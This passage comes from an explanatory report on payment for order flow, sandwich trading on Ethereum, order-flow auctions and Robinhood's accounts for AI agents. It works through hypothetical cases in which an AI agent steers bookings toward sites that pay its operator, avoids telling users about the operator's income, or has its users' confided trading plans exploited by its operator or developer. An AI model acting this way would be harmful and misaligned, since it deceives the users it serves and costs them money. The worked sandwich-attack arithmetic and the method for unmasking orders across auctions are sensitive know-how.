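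Schwarz and colleagues cite two older works to support this concern. In a theoretical model by Parlour and Rajan (2003), wider spreads more than offset the payments. In a laboratory experiment by Bloomfield and O'Hara (1997), spreads widened as more orders went to favoured dealers. Citadel itself told the SEC in 2004 that payment for order flow created serious conflicts of interest and "should be banned".

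The public quote can also be out of date or incomplete. In *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow*, Levy traded random stocks at random times through randomly chosen brokers, and compared orders placed with brokers that took payments with orders sent directly to the market. The direct orders also received significant price improvement. Beating the public quote is therefore weak evidence that a wholesaler has given a customer a good deal. Levy did not consider payment for order flow clearly good or bad overall. *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement* calls for better disclosure and a more precise definition of best execution.

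Researchers disagree about whether more competition between wholesalers would help. In later work, Schwarz and colleagues found that some brokers kept sending many orders to wholesalers with worse prices. When a new wholesaler, Jane Street, began filling Robinhood's orders, the existing wholesalers improved their prices. Dyhrberg and colleagues, however, found that costs rose when a large new wholesaler entered, because the existing ones lost some of the advantage of handling orders in bulk.

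### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has banned payment for order flow. According to ESMA's *Article 39a prohibition receiving payment*, a firm acting for retail clients may not accept any fee, commission or other benefit from a third party for sending clients' orders to a particular trading venue. Discounts on a venue's fees are allowed only if they appear in its public price list and go entirely to the client. The ban took effect in March 2024, but countries where brokers already took payments could exempt their domestic business until 30 June 2026. Germany used this exemption, and when it ended, the German broker Trade Republic overhauled its service and offered access to 30 exchanges, as ntv's *Trade Republic baut nach EU-Verbot sein Angebot um* (2026) reported.

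According to ESMA's *Payment for order flow (PFOF) prohibition and client instructions for order executions* (2026), the ban applies even when the client has instructed the firm to use a particular venue. This is stricter than the rule in *Boardman*, where informed consent would have been a defence.

In July 2026 BaFin, the German financial regulator, described three ways firms might try to evade the ban (summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *PFOF Ban*, 2026). A wholesaler could pay the client, who would pass the money to the broker. A second broker could stand between the first and the wholesaler to hide that the orders came from retail clients. Or a broker's group could own a trading venue that charged inflated fees. BaFin treats all three as violations because it judges an arrangement by its economic effect, not its legal form.

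BaFin allows a broker to fill its clients' orders itself and keep the trading profit, as long as it takes the risk and still provides best execution. Larger brokers may be able to do this without changing their business much, while smaller ones will struggle. A conflict of interest remains, as the law firm A&O Shearman says in the title of its commentary, *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't*. A broker that is also the market maker keeps whatever it doesn't give the client, so it still has an incentive to give clients a poor price.

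The United Kingdom banned payment for order flow in 2012, but the Financial Conduct Authority announced in March 2026 that it would review its position that year. It told The TRADE that any proposals would follow "in due course" (*FCA eyes potential payment for order flow shake up*, 2026).

The United States still permits the payments. In December 2022 the SEC proposed requiring brokers to offer most retail orders in brief open auctions before a wholesaler could fill them, an idea that developers have also tried on blockchains. It estimated that this could save retail investors about $1.5 billion a year, but industry commentators disputed the estimate. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025 under a new chair. Separate rules from 2024, which require better disclosure of execution quality, remain in place. These could make it easier to see the differences that Schwarz and colleagues found.

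### Paying an AI agent for where it sends requests

The operator of an AI agent could sell its users' requests in much the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room that costs $200 on every public website, and a booking site would give up $10 to win the booking. The site could charge the user $190, or charge $200 and pay the operator $10. The site earns the same either way, so the operator can decide whether the user or the operator gets the $10. A user who checks the public price would see nothing wrong with paying $200.

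This user has less protection than Robinhood's customers had. US brokers generally have to fill small share orders at the best public quote or better, which limits how much a customer can lose to bad routing. Hotel rooms have no official best quote, so the agent could book through another site that charged $215 and paid the operator $20, much like the $450 purchase in Riedl and Desai's example.

Robinhood's routing program suggests how an operator could bias the result without giving the AI agent a disloyal instruction. The agent could try to find the cheapest room but search only sites that pay the operator. Someone who checked its choices against those sites alone would find no fault, so a tester would have to compare its bookings with those available from sites the operator left out. Even that might not be enough, because a site could charge different prices to different agents' users,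 as wholesalers do with brokers' customers.

An operator could also control what its AI agent tells users about the operator's income. Robinhood had to train its staff to avoid the subject, but an operator could make an agent avoid it with one line of instructions. An accurate statement in the terms and conditions might not protect a brokerage that did this, since Robinhood's quarterly filings did not excuse its misleading answers.

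Payments may affect which product the agent recommends as well as where it buys. Ernst and Spatt found that payments were small for shares but large for options on individual companies. A broker that receives these payments has a reason to encourage customers to trade options, and its agent could do so while helping a user think through an investment. Best execution would not prevent this, because it concerns how a broker fills an order, not whether the customer should have placed it. Rules on investment advice might apply.

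Standing instructions could be another source of profit. The newsletter Quant Papers describes research on savings plans, in which people's accounts automatically buy investments. Market makers charged about one basis point more ($1 on a $10,000 purchase) for these predictable orders than for trades people placed individually. The researchers could not attribute the difference to the risk of holding the shares. An AI agent that buys the same fund for a user every Monday may be equally predictable.

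BaFin's approach would cover an operator that disguised a payment as a consulting fee or a discount on cloud computing. It would be less effective against an operator that owned the booking site, because the $10 would be part of the site's ordinary profit and no third party would have paid anything.

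## Sandwich trading on Ethereum and the attempts to pay users back

A US broker decides which wholesaler sees a customer's order first. On Ethereum, a network whose computers keep a shared public record of payments and trades, anyone can see an ordinary order before it goes through. People who run trading programs can trade just before and after it and make the user pay more, although the user never hired them or told them anything.

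### Who puts transactions in order

A user's wallet, the software that holds the keys to their funds, turns an instruction into a transaction, signs it and sends it to the network. The transaction waits in a public queue, the mempool, until the network includes it in a block, a group of transactions added about every 12 seconds. The transactions in a block take effect one at a time, so a trade's position in the block can change its price.

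Computers called validators take turns adding blocks, and most use blocks that someone else has put together. A searcher, a program that scans pending transactions for ways to profit from their order, places its own transactions around a user's and sends the bundle to a builder. The builder assembles the block that will earn the most. A relay passes the builder's bid to the validator but hides the block's contents until the validator has signed a commitment to it. *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), filed by two traders facing fraud charges, describes this system. The system runs on software called MEV-Boost, which about 90 per cent of validators used, according to the prosecution.

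### How a pool sets its price

Many users trade with a pool, a program that holds two currencies and exchanges one for the other. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. If *x* is the amount of ETH and *y* the amount of USDC, the constant-product rule is that *xy* = *k*, where *k* stays the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Here *k* is 2 billion. (In the share example, *k* measured price impact instead.) For a very small trade, the price is *y*/*x*, or $2,000 per ETH.

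A user who spends 20,000 USDC raises the pool's holding to 2,020,000 USDC. The pool must keep 2 billion ÷ 2,020,000 = 990.10 ETH, so the user gets 9.90 ETH at an average price of $2,020. Anyone who sees the pending order can calculate its price impact exactly, which is impossible on a stock exchange.

### A sandwich trade step by step

Suppose a searcher sandwiches this purchase, spending 50,000 USDC just before it and selling the ETH just after it.

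| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | Price is $2,000 |
| Searcher spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | Searcher gets 24.39 ETH |
| User spends 20,000 USDC | 2,070,000 | 966.18 | User gets 9.43 ETH |
| Searcher sells 24.39 ETH | 2,019,032 | 990.57 | Searcher gets 50,968 USDC |

The searcher makes about $968, which comes from the user, as in the share example. The user gets 0.47 ETH less than they would have without the sandwich, worth about $950 at the starting price and $968 at the pool's price after the trades.

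A searcher with more money can take more. If it spent 2,000,000 USDC first, the user would get only 2.49 ETH and the searcher would make about $15,000. Without fees or a price limit, a searcher with enough money could take almost the entire $20,000.

### Fees and the slippage limit

Pools usually charge a fee, which makes sandwich trades less profitable. With a fee of 0.3 per cent, the user would get 9.87 ETH without the sandwich and 9.40 ETH with it. The searcher pays roughly $150 in fees on each of its two trades, so the profit on its 50,000 USDC falls to about $669. In this pool, a purchase of less than about $6,000 isn't worth attacking, because it moves the price by less than the searcher's fees.

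The user's main protection is a slippage limit, the largest shortfall from the quoted amount that they will accept. If the pool can't meet that limit, the trade fails and the user keeps their money, minus the network's processing fee. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the user must get at least 9.82 ETH, so the searcher can spend only about 5,050 USDC before the user's trade. The searcher then makes about $70 and the user loses about $99. A limit of 5 per cent would not stop the original attack, which costs the user 4.8 per cent.

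A searcher can read the slippage limit in the pending transaction and choose the largest purchase that stays within it. But a very tight limit makes the trade fail whenever the price moves slightly for unrelated reasons. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) models the searcher's profit using the same three quantities: the size of the user's trade, the depth of the pool and the slippage limit.

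### From "Flash Boys 2.0" to jaredfromsubway.eth

Bots were competing for positions in Ethereum's blocks by 2019, when *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) described their methods. Miners, who then did the work validators do now, favoured transactions that paid higher fees. In one contest, two bots raised the bidding from 25.10 to 28.81 in 1.7 seconds.

The researchers measured only simple opportunities that guaranteed a profit, such as someone offering ten times the market rate for a token, probably by mistake. These had brought in at least $6 million. Because miners chose the order of transactions, they could take such profits themselves or charge for a good position. Daian and colleagues called this miner extractable value, and warned that it could become large enough to tempt miners to rewrite past blocks. It is now called maximal extractable value, or MEV, because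 validators replaced miners in 2022.

Sandwich trades became common around 2020. The most notorious sandwich bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, appeared in early 2023, and its pseudonymous operator launched a second version in August 2024. By June 2026 the two versions had made 6.4 million transactions, according to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*. In May 2026 the bot used more than $1.14 million of ether to trade ahead of a purchase of a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The bot could have gained no more than the value of his purchase, but even tiny gains can be worth pursuing because a sandwich that fits inside one block ties up the money for only a moment.

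On 20 June 2026 someone stole about $7.5 million from the bot. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) explains how. Over several weeks, the attacker created 66 counterfeit tokens and fake pools that looked like profitable opportunities. To trade in them, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to spend its real tokens. In small trades, the programs used up this permission and the bot made a profit, but in larger trades they left the permission open. The attacker eventually used all the open permissions at once to take the bot's tokens.

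In a message that began "Well played", the bot's operator asked the attacker to return about half the money within 48 hours and threatened legal action. Protos reported that people who said the bot had sandwiched them were also writing to the attacker to ask for compensation from the proceeds.

### How much do users lose?

Explorers, websites that analyse public transactions, can greatly exaggerate the losses because they have to put a price on obscure tokens. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on the forum of Flashbots, the organisation that created MEV-Boost, examined 30 days of data from the explorer EigenPhi. It found that three trades accounted for $4.70 million of the $4.75 million in reported sandwich profits, although their real profits were close to zero.

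In one of these trades, a user spent $1.44 on an obscure token and the explorer reported a loss of $1.79 million. The token's program took 90 per cent of every trade as a fee. The explorer did not account for this fee, so it credited the bot with tokens it didn't have. In another trade, someone had paid 50 cents for a tiny fraction of a token, which implied a price of $5 billion for a whole one. The explorer used that price to value the bot's holding.

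Correcting the three trades reduces the bots' average profit from about $76 to under $1 per attack, and the average cost to users from about $98 to $22. These averages imply about 62,000 attacks in the 30 days, costing users roughly $1.3 million, or $16 million a year at that rate. Flashbots has an interest in making Ethereum look safe and corrected only three trades, but anyone can check its corrections against the public record.

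The same data suggest that competition left searchers with very little. Their bots spent $1.4 million on attacks, about as much as users lost. The network destroyed part of this as a basic fee, and the rest went to builders and validators, who controlled the order of transactions and so received most of the remaining gain.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds by tricking sandwich bots. They offered bait transactions that appeared to buy obscure tokens, and the bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards. The brothers ran a validator, and when it was its turn to propose a block, it sent an invalid signature that made MEV-Boost reveal the block's contents early. They then replaced the bait purchases with sales, which left the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

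Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, money laundering conspiracy and related offences. After a three-week trial, the jury could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Jurors had told her that some of them had cried and many had not slept (DL News, *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*). Prosecutors quickly asked for a new trial, to begin as early as February 2026 (Bloomberg, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025).

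There was no second trial. At a hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by switching the bait from a purchase to a sale, and had deceived MEV-Boost with the invalid signature. The defence replied that the bait contained no promise about the order of transactions in the block.

Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, finding that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. In *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, Pearl (2026) quotes Clarke's view that a validator's signature identifies who is proposing a block, so that Ethereum's economic incentives can work. In *Code is Law*, Toon (2026) reports that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

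The ruling does not establish that sandwich trading is lawful. The sandwich traders were the alleged victims, and Clarke considered only whether the evidence could support the charges against the brothers. She expressly left open whether the brothers had acted morally or committed other crimes, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported. The brothers had communicated with the bots' owners only through transactions, whereas Mark Johnson had spoken to Cairn's adviser.

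### Does a searcher owe the user anything?

The usual defence of searchers is that the queue is public and they have promised users nothing. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, made a similar argument about validators in a brief supporting the brothers. It argued that the network is designed on the assumption that validators will pursue their own profit, and that they agree to no terms of use, unlike traders on a regulated exchange, who must accept its rules before they can trade. The group quoted Buterin as writing that if "code is law" then the bots and the brothers were both "playing a fair game".

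This is a good answer to a claim of disloyalty, because a searcher that reads the public queue has received nothing in confidence and could make the same trade without any relationship with the user. Daian and colleagues observed that front-running usually depends on privileged access, such as a broker's, and that no single party acts as the broker on a decentralised exchange.

The fact that orders are public is a weaker answer to the complaint that sandwich trading is harmful. Many users don't know that their orders are public, so it is doubtful that they have accepted the risk. The searcher also isn't much like a trader who studies public data and bets on a guess, because a bundle fixes the sequence of trades in advance and removes most of the searcher's risk. A legislature could ban sandwich trades for these reasons without deciding that searchers are anyone's agents.

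### Why a hired wallet or agent is different

The defence fails for a wallet or AI agent that the user has chosen to carry out the order. The wallet or agent learns of the order from the user before it reaches the queue, and its operator may have learned about the user's plans from earlier conversations. Section 8.05 of the *Restatement*, on confidential information, would make it hard for a trading agent's operator to argue that it was just another observer of the queue.

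Publishing the order would not release the operator from its duty. Under FINRA's Rule 5270, a block order counts as non-public at least until it has traded, and an order in Ethereum's queue has not yet traded. The rule from *Boardman* is stricter, because it would apply even if a stranger could have made the same profit.

A hired agent can also make the order easier to exploit by setting a looser slippage limit. In the earlier example, a limit of 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent would raise the searcher's profit from $70 to $669. Even if the operator owned the searcher or took a share of its profit, the public record would show only an ordinary sandwich trade and a user with a loose limit. An operator that chose the same limit carelessly and gained nothing from it would have served the user badly, but not disloyally.

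Clarke's reasoning would be of little help to such an operator. She relied on there being no terms of use and no false statement, but a wallet usually has terms and may advertise that it protects users from front-running. If the operator then sold users' orders to searchers, prosecutors could cite the kind of misrepresentation they failed to find in the Peraire-Bueno case.

There is some evidence that the software users choose leaks their orders. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) studied three years of sandwich trades against orders that were supposed to have some protection. On Solana, a blockchain with no public queue, they found 28 million such trades, with gross profits of $383 million. Until 2025, the attacks were concentrated around certain validators. Since then, the victims have increasingly been users of particular applications, which suggests that those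 applications exposed their orders. The researchers inferred this from trading patterns, which don't prove that any application sold orders deliberately.

### Sending orders privately

A wallet can keep an order out of the public queue by sending it through a private service that passes it directly to builders. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that by March 2026, 85 per cent of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, and 95 per cent of trading by value, went through private routes. Users of these routes must trust the service and the builders, who can read the whole order and decide what comes before it.

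Builders have some reason not to abuse private orders, because they compete to assemble the most valuable block and a builder that loses access to those orders is less likely to win. Heimbach and colleagues found no clear sign that attacks on private orders were concentrated in particular builders' blocks.

Rollups are newer networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. One company often orders a rollup's transactions and keeps pending ones hidden. Gogol and colleagues found that most apparent sandwich trades on major rollups with private queues were false positives, and that the median attack lost money. Among these rollups, Heimbach and colleagues found no sandwich trades by persistent bots on Arbitrum and 1,889 on Base. Users are still exposed to the company that can see and order all their transactions.

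### Trading after the user

Even a perfectly private purchase gives others a chance to profit. Ignoring fees, the user's 20,000 USDC purchase raises the pool's price to about $2,040, while ETH still costs $2,000 elsewhere. A searcher can buy 9.90 ETH there for $19,802, sell it to the pool for $20,000, and make $198. With the pool's 0.3 per cent fee, the maximum profit is about $142.

This is back-running, or trading after the user. It can't worsen the user's price, because the user's trade has already taken effect. The operator in the *Boardman* section who sold shares just after a user's last purchase did something similar.

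Price impact cost the user the same $198, since the order would have bought 10 ETH instead of 9.90 if all of it had traded at $2,000. An order-flow auction sells the right to trade after the user and gives the user most of the winning bid. If a searcher bid the full $198 and the user got 90 per cent, the refund would be $178, and the user would in effect have paid $2,002 per ETH instead of $2,020.

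A sandwich ends with a trade after the user's, so an auction must check that the searcher does not also trade before the user. Ethereum's order-flow auctions reject bundles that place the searcher's trade ahead of the user's, even if the searcher offers more money. The check is harder when an agent splits a large purchase into parts, because a trade after one part comes before the next. A searcher that sells ETH and brings the price back down helps the user with the remaining parts, but a searcher that buys because it expects more orders is front-running them.

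### Who sees the order

Searchers need some information about an order to bid for it, but the same information could help them attack it. The main services handle this problem differently.

| Route | Who can see the order | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public queue | Everyone, in full | The user's slippage limit |
| Private submission | The service and builders | Builders' wish to keep receiving orders |
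| MEV-Share | Also any searcher, in part | The user chooses which details to reveal |
| MEV Blocker | Also searchers, without the signature or slippage limit | Fake orders hide the real ones |
| Blink | Also approved searchers, in full | Checks on who may join |

Flashbots runs MEV-Share. MEV Blocker, launched in 2023, uses fake orders, so a searcher who tries to trade ahead may be acting on a purchase that will never happen. Fake orders can also help an auditor check whether an agent misuses real ones. Blink merged with a similar service, Merkle, in 2026.

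### How much users get back

The best direct comparison comes from Vinyas and Janicot's *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025). Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent 273 transactions through each of four services at the same time. Of these, 120 were exchanges of one currency for another. MEV Blocker returned an average of 0.0035 ETH per exchange, or $7 at $2,000 per ETH. MEV-Share returned about 0.0009 ETH, although the study's summary gives 0.0016. Blink returned nothing, and the study's figures for Merkle are also inconsistent.

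Most of the test trades earned no refund. Trades between ETH and USDC never did, because the pools were so deep that the trades barely moved the price. A user who buys a common token can therefore expect little or nothing back. The price of the trade can matter more than the refund. MEV Blocker's prices were on average 0.21 per cent better than those from Flashbots' service, which would save $42 on a $20,000 purchase, though the difference was only weakly significant. Vinyas and Janicot worked for CoW DAO, the organisation associated with MEV Blocker, so independent tests would be more convincing.

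The 90 per cent refund is a share of the winning bid, which may be much less than the searcher's profit. If only one searcher notices the $198 opportunity, it could bid $20, and the user would get $18. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) found that users got the smallest share of the revenue from MEV-Share and searchers the largest. Users of MEV Blocker got about as much as builders and validators.

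The refund may also not reach the user. MEV Blocker and Flashbots send it to the user's address or to another designated address. Blink and Merkle paid the business that supplied the order, if it had registered for refunds, and otherwise kept the money. The operator of a wallet or AI agent could therefore collect the refund on every trade its users made. This would be a form of payment for order flow, and under the *Restatement* the operator would need the user's informed consent to keep the refund.

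### How private orders leak

Auctions hide users' orders from the public but show them to searchers who might attack them. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwich trades on Ethereum against orders that had never entered the public queue. Seven bots made these trades, and similarities in their code suggest that one person or group controlled them all. About two-thirds of the orders that were successfully attacked had passed through at least one auction. This does not show that the auctions leaked the orders, because many private orders that nobody attacked probably passed through them too.

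The study identifies a way to defeat the protections of two auctions by combining their data. MEV-Share publishes a scrambled version of each order's identifying code. MEV Blocker shows searchers the codes of both real and fake orders. A searcher can scramble the MEV Blocker codes in the same way and look for matches on MEV-Share. A match reveals that the order is real and may add details that MEV Blocker left out. A wallet that sends an order to both services to seek a better refund can therefore weaken the protection of each. Among victims that the researchers could link to an auction, 28 per cent appeared in both.

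Blink's approved searchers don't need this trick, because they receive the whole order. From August 2025, 86 per cent of the victims linked to any auction appeared in Blink's data. The attacker might still have learned of those orders elsewhere. One of the paper's authors works for Flashbots, which competes with Blink.

Private orders also leak when a validator publishes a block too late for the network to accept it, because everyone can then read the orders inside. The researchers found 2,875 orders that a bot sandwiched after such an accident.

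Attacks on private orders seem to be much rarer than attacks on public ones. In the latest period, Heimbach and colleagues counted about 59 a day, while Flashbots' figures imply roughly 2,000 sandwich trades a day in total. Those attacking private orders seem to have had worse information. A median of 58 other transactions separated their first trade from the victim's, compared with one in the public queue, and fees took 59 per cent of their gross profit. But individual victims can still lose a considerable amount. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000, or $131 per order.

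### Batch auctions

A batch auction removes the advantage of trading first. The exchange collects orders for a short time, then fills all orders for the same currency pair at one price. A searcher that put both a purchase and a sale in the same batch as the user's order would buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) mentions frequent batch auctions as a proposed defence against sandwich trades within one block.

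CoW Swap, an exchange associated with CoW DAO, uses this approach. A user signs an order stating what they want to trade and the worst price they will accept. Firms called solvers then compete to fill the orders on the best terms. If one user wants to spend 20,000 USDC and another wants to sell 10 ETH, a solver could match them at $2,000 per ETH. The buyer would get the full 10 ETH because a trade that doesn't go through a pool has no price impact.

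The user still has to trust that solvers will compete. A solver sees the orders before filling them and could trade elsewhere first. Without a serious rival, it could offer a price only slightly better than the user's limit and keep the difference. If it has to fill part of the batch from an ordinary pool, a searcher could sandwich that trade unless the solver sends it privately.

A profit that depends on several users' orders is also hard to divide. Suppose two orders create a $100 profit together but nothing separately. The Shapley value, a method that pays each participant the average amount they add, would give each user $50. But anyone can open a new Ethereum account for free. If one user split an order between two accounts, and the profit required all three parts, each account would receive about $33 and that user would collect about $67. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate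 Mechanisms* concludes that some refunds that are possible among identifiable users become impossible when people can create false identities.

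## Robinhood's accounts for AI agents

On Ethereum, strangers can exploit an order because they can read it in a public queue. When a customer connects an AI agent to a brokerage account, the problem is instead that the order passes through several companies that see it before it reaches the market.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened its brokerage to AI agents made by other companies (Robinhood, 2026). The service began with shares and later added options. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, although Robinhood had 27.7 million customers and some people were using the agents mainly for research. Other brokers offer similar connections. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an industry review that found them at 7 of 14 brokers.

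### Connecting an agent

A customer adds Robinhood's link to the settings of an AI product such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, then signs in to Robinhood to approve the connection. The customer then opens a separate "Agentic" account and deposits money for the agent to use. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI model use tools in another company's software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for looking up positions and prices, and for simulating, placing and cancelling orders.

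The agent can trade only in the separate account, so it can't sell the customer's other investments. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including positions, balances, past orders and watchlists of investments the customer is following. Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched on the same day, is more restrictive. By default, an agent can use one virtual card and can't see any other account information. A trading agent has some reason to see the customer's other accounts, for example to avoid buying more of a share the customer already owns, but many tasks don't require this.

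At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer can also tell the agent to trade without asking. By October, Robinhood was offering agents inside its own app, and its *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default. Approval is often optional elsewhere. Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined, 17 could trade without a mandatory human step.

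Robinhood holds the customer responsible for every trade, including those the agent makes without confirmation. It says that it does not supervise or audit outside agents, and that the AI provider's terms govern any data the customer shares with that provider. The customer also accepts the risk of how the provider uses the data. This general warning may protect Robinhood from a claim, but it is not the informed consent that the provider would need under the *Restatement* to trade ahead of the customer.

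### One sale, from message to market

Suppose Ana has connected an outside agent to Robinhood. She owns 4,000 shares in a small company, each worth $20. Her main account holds 3,500 of them, and the agent's account holds the other 500. She decides to buy a house.

| Time | What happens | Who can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Ana tells the agent she needs $80,000 by Friday | The operator and the developer |
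| Monday, 8.01 p.m. | The agent looks up her holdings and finds the 4,000 shares | The operator and the developer; Robinhood sees only the lookup |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The agent simulates a sale of 500 shares | The operator, the developer and Robinhood |
| Tuesday, 10.05 a.m. | Ana approves the sale and the agent places the order | The same three companies, then a market maker |
| Moments later | The market maker fills the order and reports the trade | Everyone |

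By 8.01 p.m. on Monday, anyone who can read the conversation can infer that Ana will probably sell all 4,000 shares within four days. Tuesday's order is for only 500 of them. Ana must sell the other 3,500 herself, because the agent can't trade in her main account. A rule that protected only the orders an agent receives therefore wouldn't cover most of what the operator and developer know about her sale.

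The preview helps Ana catch mistakes, but it also lets Robinhood see the planned sale five minutes before she places the order. Robinhood would learn of her interest even if she then changed her mind, much as a registrar learns of someone's interest in a domain name when they search for it.

If Ana uses Claude or ChatGPT directly, one company is both operator and developer. She might instead use another business's service. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, for example, describes a dashboard where users can link their Robinhood accounts to agents they have created. The operator of such a service may be able to read Ana's message before the model receives it.

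The operator's own terms limit what it may do with the message, and a court might apply the *Restatement*'s ban on using a principal's confidential information. FINRA's rules would probably not bind an operator that isn't a broker. Insider-trading law can apply to people outside the industry who secretly trade on information given to them in confidence. But prosecutors would have to prove that the operator owed Ana a duty of trust, which was a weak point in the case against Mark Johnson of HSBC. They would also have to show that the information was material, and a sale of 4,000 shares might be too small to qualify.

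**The developer.** When Ana connects an outside agent herself, the developer's terms with her apply. When Robinhood supplies the agent, it can impose stricter limits on the developer by contract. One example appears in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which Robinhood wrote for employees testing the in-app agent. The terms for customers may differ. The test version used an Anthropic model, and Anthropic received users' prompts, positions, watchlists, order histories and simulated orders. Anthropic's contract with Robinhood allowed it to use this data only to provide the service, not to train models. Such a contract would bar the developer from trading on Ana's plans or selling them, whether or not she lost money.

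The agreement also warned testers that Robinhood does not control how the provider processes data on its own systems. Both companies stored the agent's memory of each tester's holdings and past conversations, so a plan to sell could remain available long after the tester mentioned it. Add-ons from other companies could expose the data further, and Robinhood let testers install only those it had approved.

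Robinhood, as the broker, has the clearest legal duties. Once it accepts Ana's order, FINRA's Rule 5320 restricts it from selling the same stock for itself first. At 10 a.m. the order has only been simulated, so that rule would not yet apply. Rule 5270 could apply if a block trade were imminent, but 500 shares would rarely count as a block. The remaining limits are FINRA's general requirement of fair conduct, privacy law and Robinhood's own policies. Robinhood's support pages on agent accounts set no specific limit on how the company may use simulated orders or an agent's lookups.

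Robinhood collects this kind of data. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reported that a revised privacy policy covers customers' activity "whether directly or through an external artificial intelligence (AI) agent". At launch, Robinhood said its support team could check what a customer had asked an agent to do, which suggests it may receive part of the request as well as the order. Robinhood's agreement with employee testers let it keep their prompts and the agent's answers and actions for purposes including compliance and product improvement. Robinhood would have a weak case for claiming that a user's permission to use prompts for product improvement also allowed it to trade on them.

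The market maker learns of the sale last, often after paying Robinhood for the order. Rule 5320 also protects other brokers' customers, so the market maker can't accept Ana's order and then sell ahead of it, but it can buy her shares for itself and profit from the spread.

The Information suggests that agents could change the value of these orders in two ways. If agents react to news faster than people do, market makers may earn less from trading with the agents and pay Robinhood less. But if agents follow strategies that are easy to anticipate, their orders may be worth more. One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. A market maker that worked out this pattern from past trades could predict the agent's next purchase before there was an order for Rule 5320 to protect.

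### Knowing what many users intend

A company that handles many users' conversations could profit without singling out Ana. Suppose 600 users of one AI model tell it on the same evening that they each plan to sell 100 shares of a company trading at $20. If each of those 60,000 shares lowers the price by the same amount as in the first example, the sales will lower it by 12 cents.

The developer borrows 10,000 shares, sells them before the users sell theirs, and buys them back afterwards. It makes 12 cents a share, or $1,200. Each user receives $2 less on a sale of about $2,000. If half the users change their minds, the developer still makes $600. It needs only a count of planned sales, so removing names from the conversations would not stop it. It could also sell the count to a hedge fund instead of trading.

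US privacy rules for brokers do not prevent this, because they exclude aggregate data that identifies nobody. A contract like the one covering Robinhood's test agent would prevent it, because it bars using the data for anything except providing the service. Proposals to make AI providers fiduciaries vary. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would forbid an agent to use information in ways that harm the user. That rule would cover the $2 loss if someone can detect it, but it might not cover a developer that waited until everyone had sold.

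Users with agent accounts are probably too few to reveal much about the shares of large companies, and many people who talk about selling never do. But a developer can learn from anyone who discusses investments with its model, including people who have never connected a brokerage account. And 60,000 shares can be a large order in a small company.

A developer might even predict trades without reading any messages, because it knows how its model tends to decide. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for trading algorithms that many investors share. Insiders who know a secret algorithm's next trade can exploit the investors, but if the algorithm is public, outsiders can run a copy and trade first. The researchers proved that insiders can have this unfair advantage only if the algorithm is at least partly private. They also simulated a profitable algorithm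 using a year of data from Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum. Even a small leak of the algorithm's plans let an insider take significant value, and defending a public version against outsiders also reduced profits.

Conventional investment firms keep their algorithms secret and are subject to investor-protection law. Fábrega and colleagues point out that services that never hold customers' money usually fall outside these protections. Their model fits AI agents only partly, because each user can give an agent different instructions.

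### What two fleets of agents did

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of deployed trading agents. It covers two fleets run by DX Research Group, a laboratory. For the first, in February and March 2026, users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each controlled by an agent. The agents all used the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that people buy mainly to speculate. Users could adjust five settings and write a strategy, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. The second fleet ran from June and had between 500 and 599 agents in total, most of them trading with pretend money on contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets.

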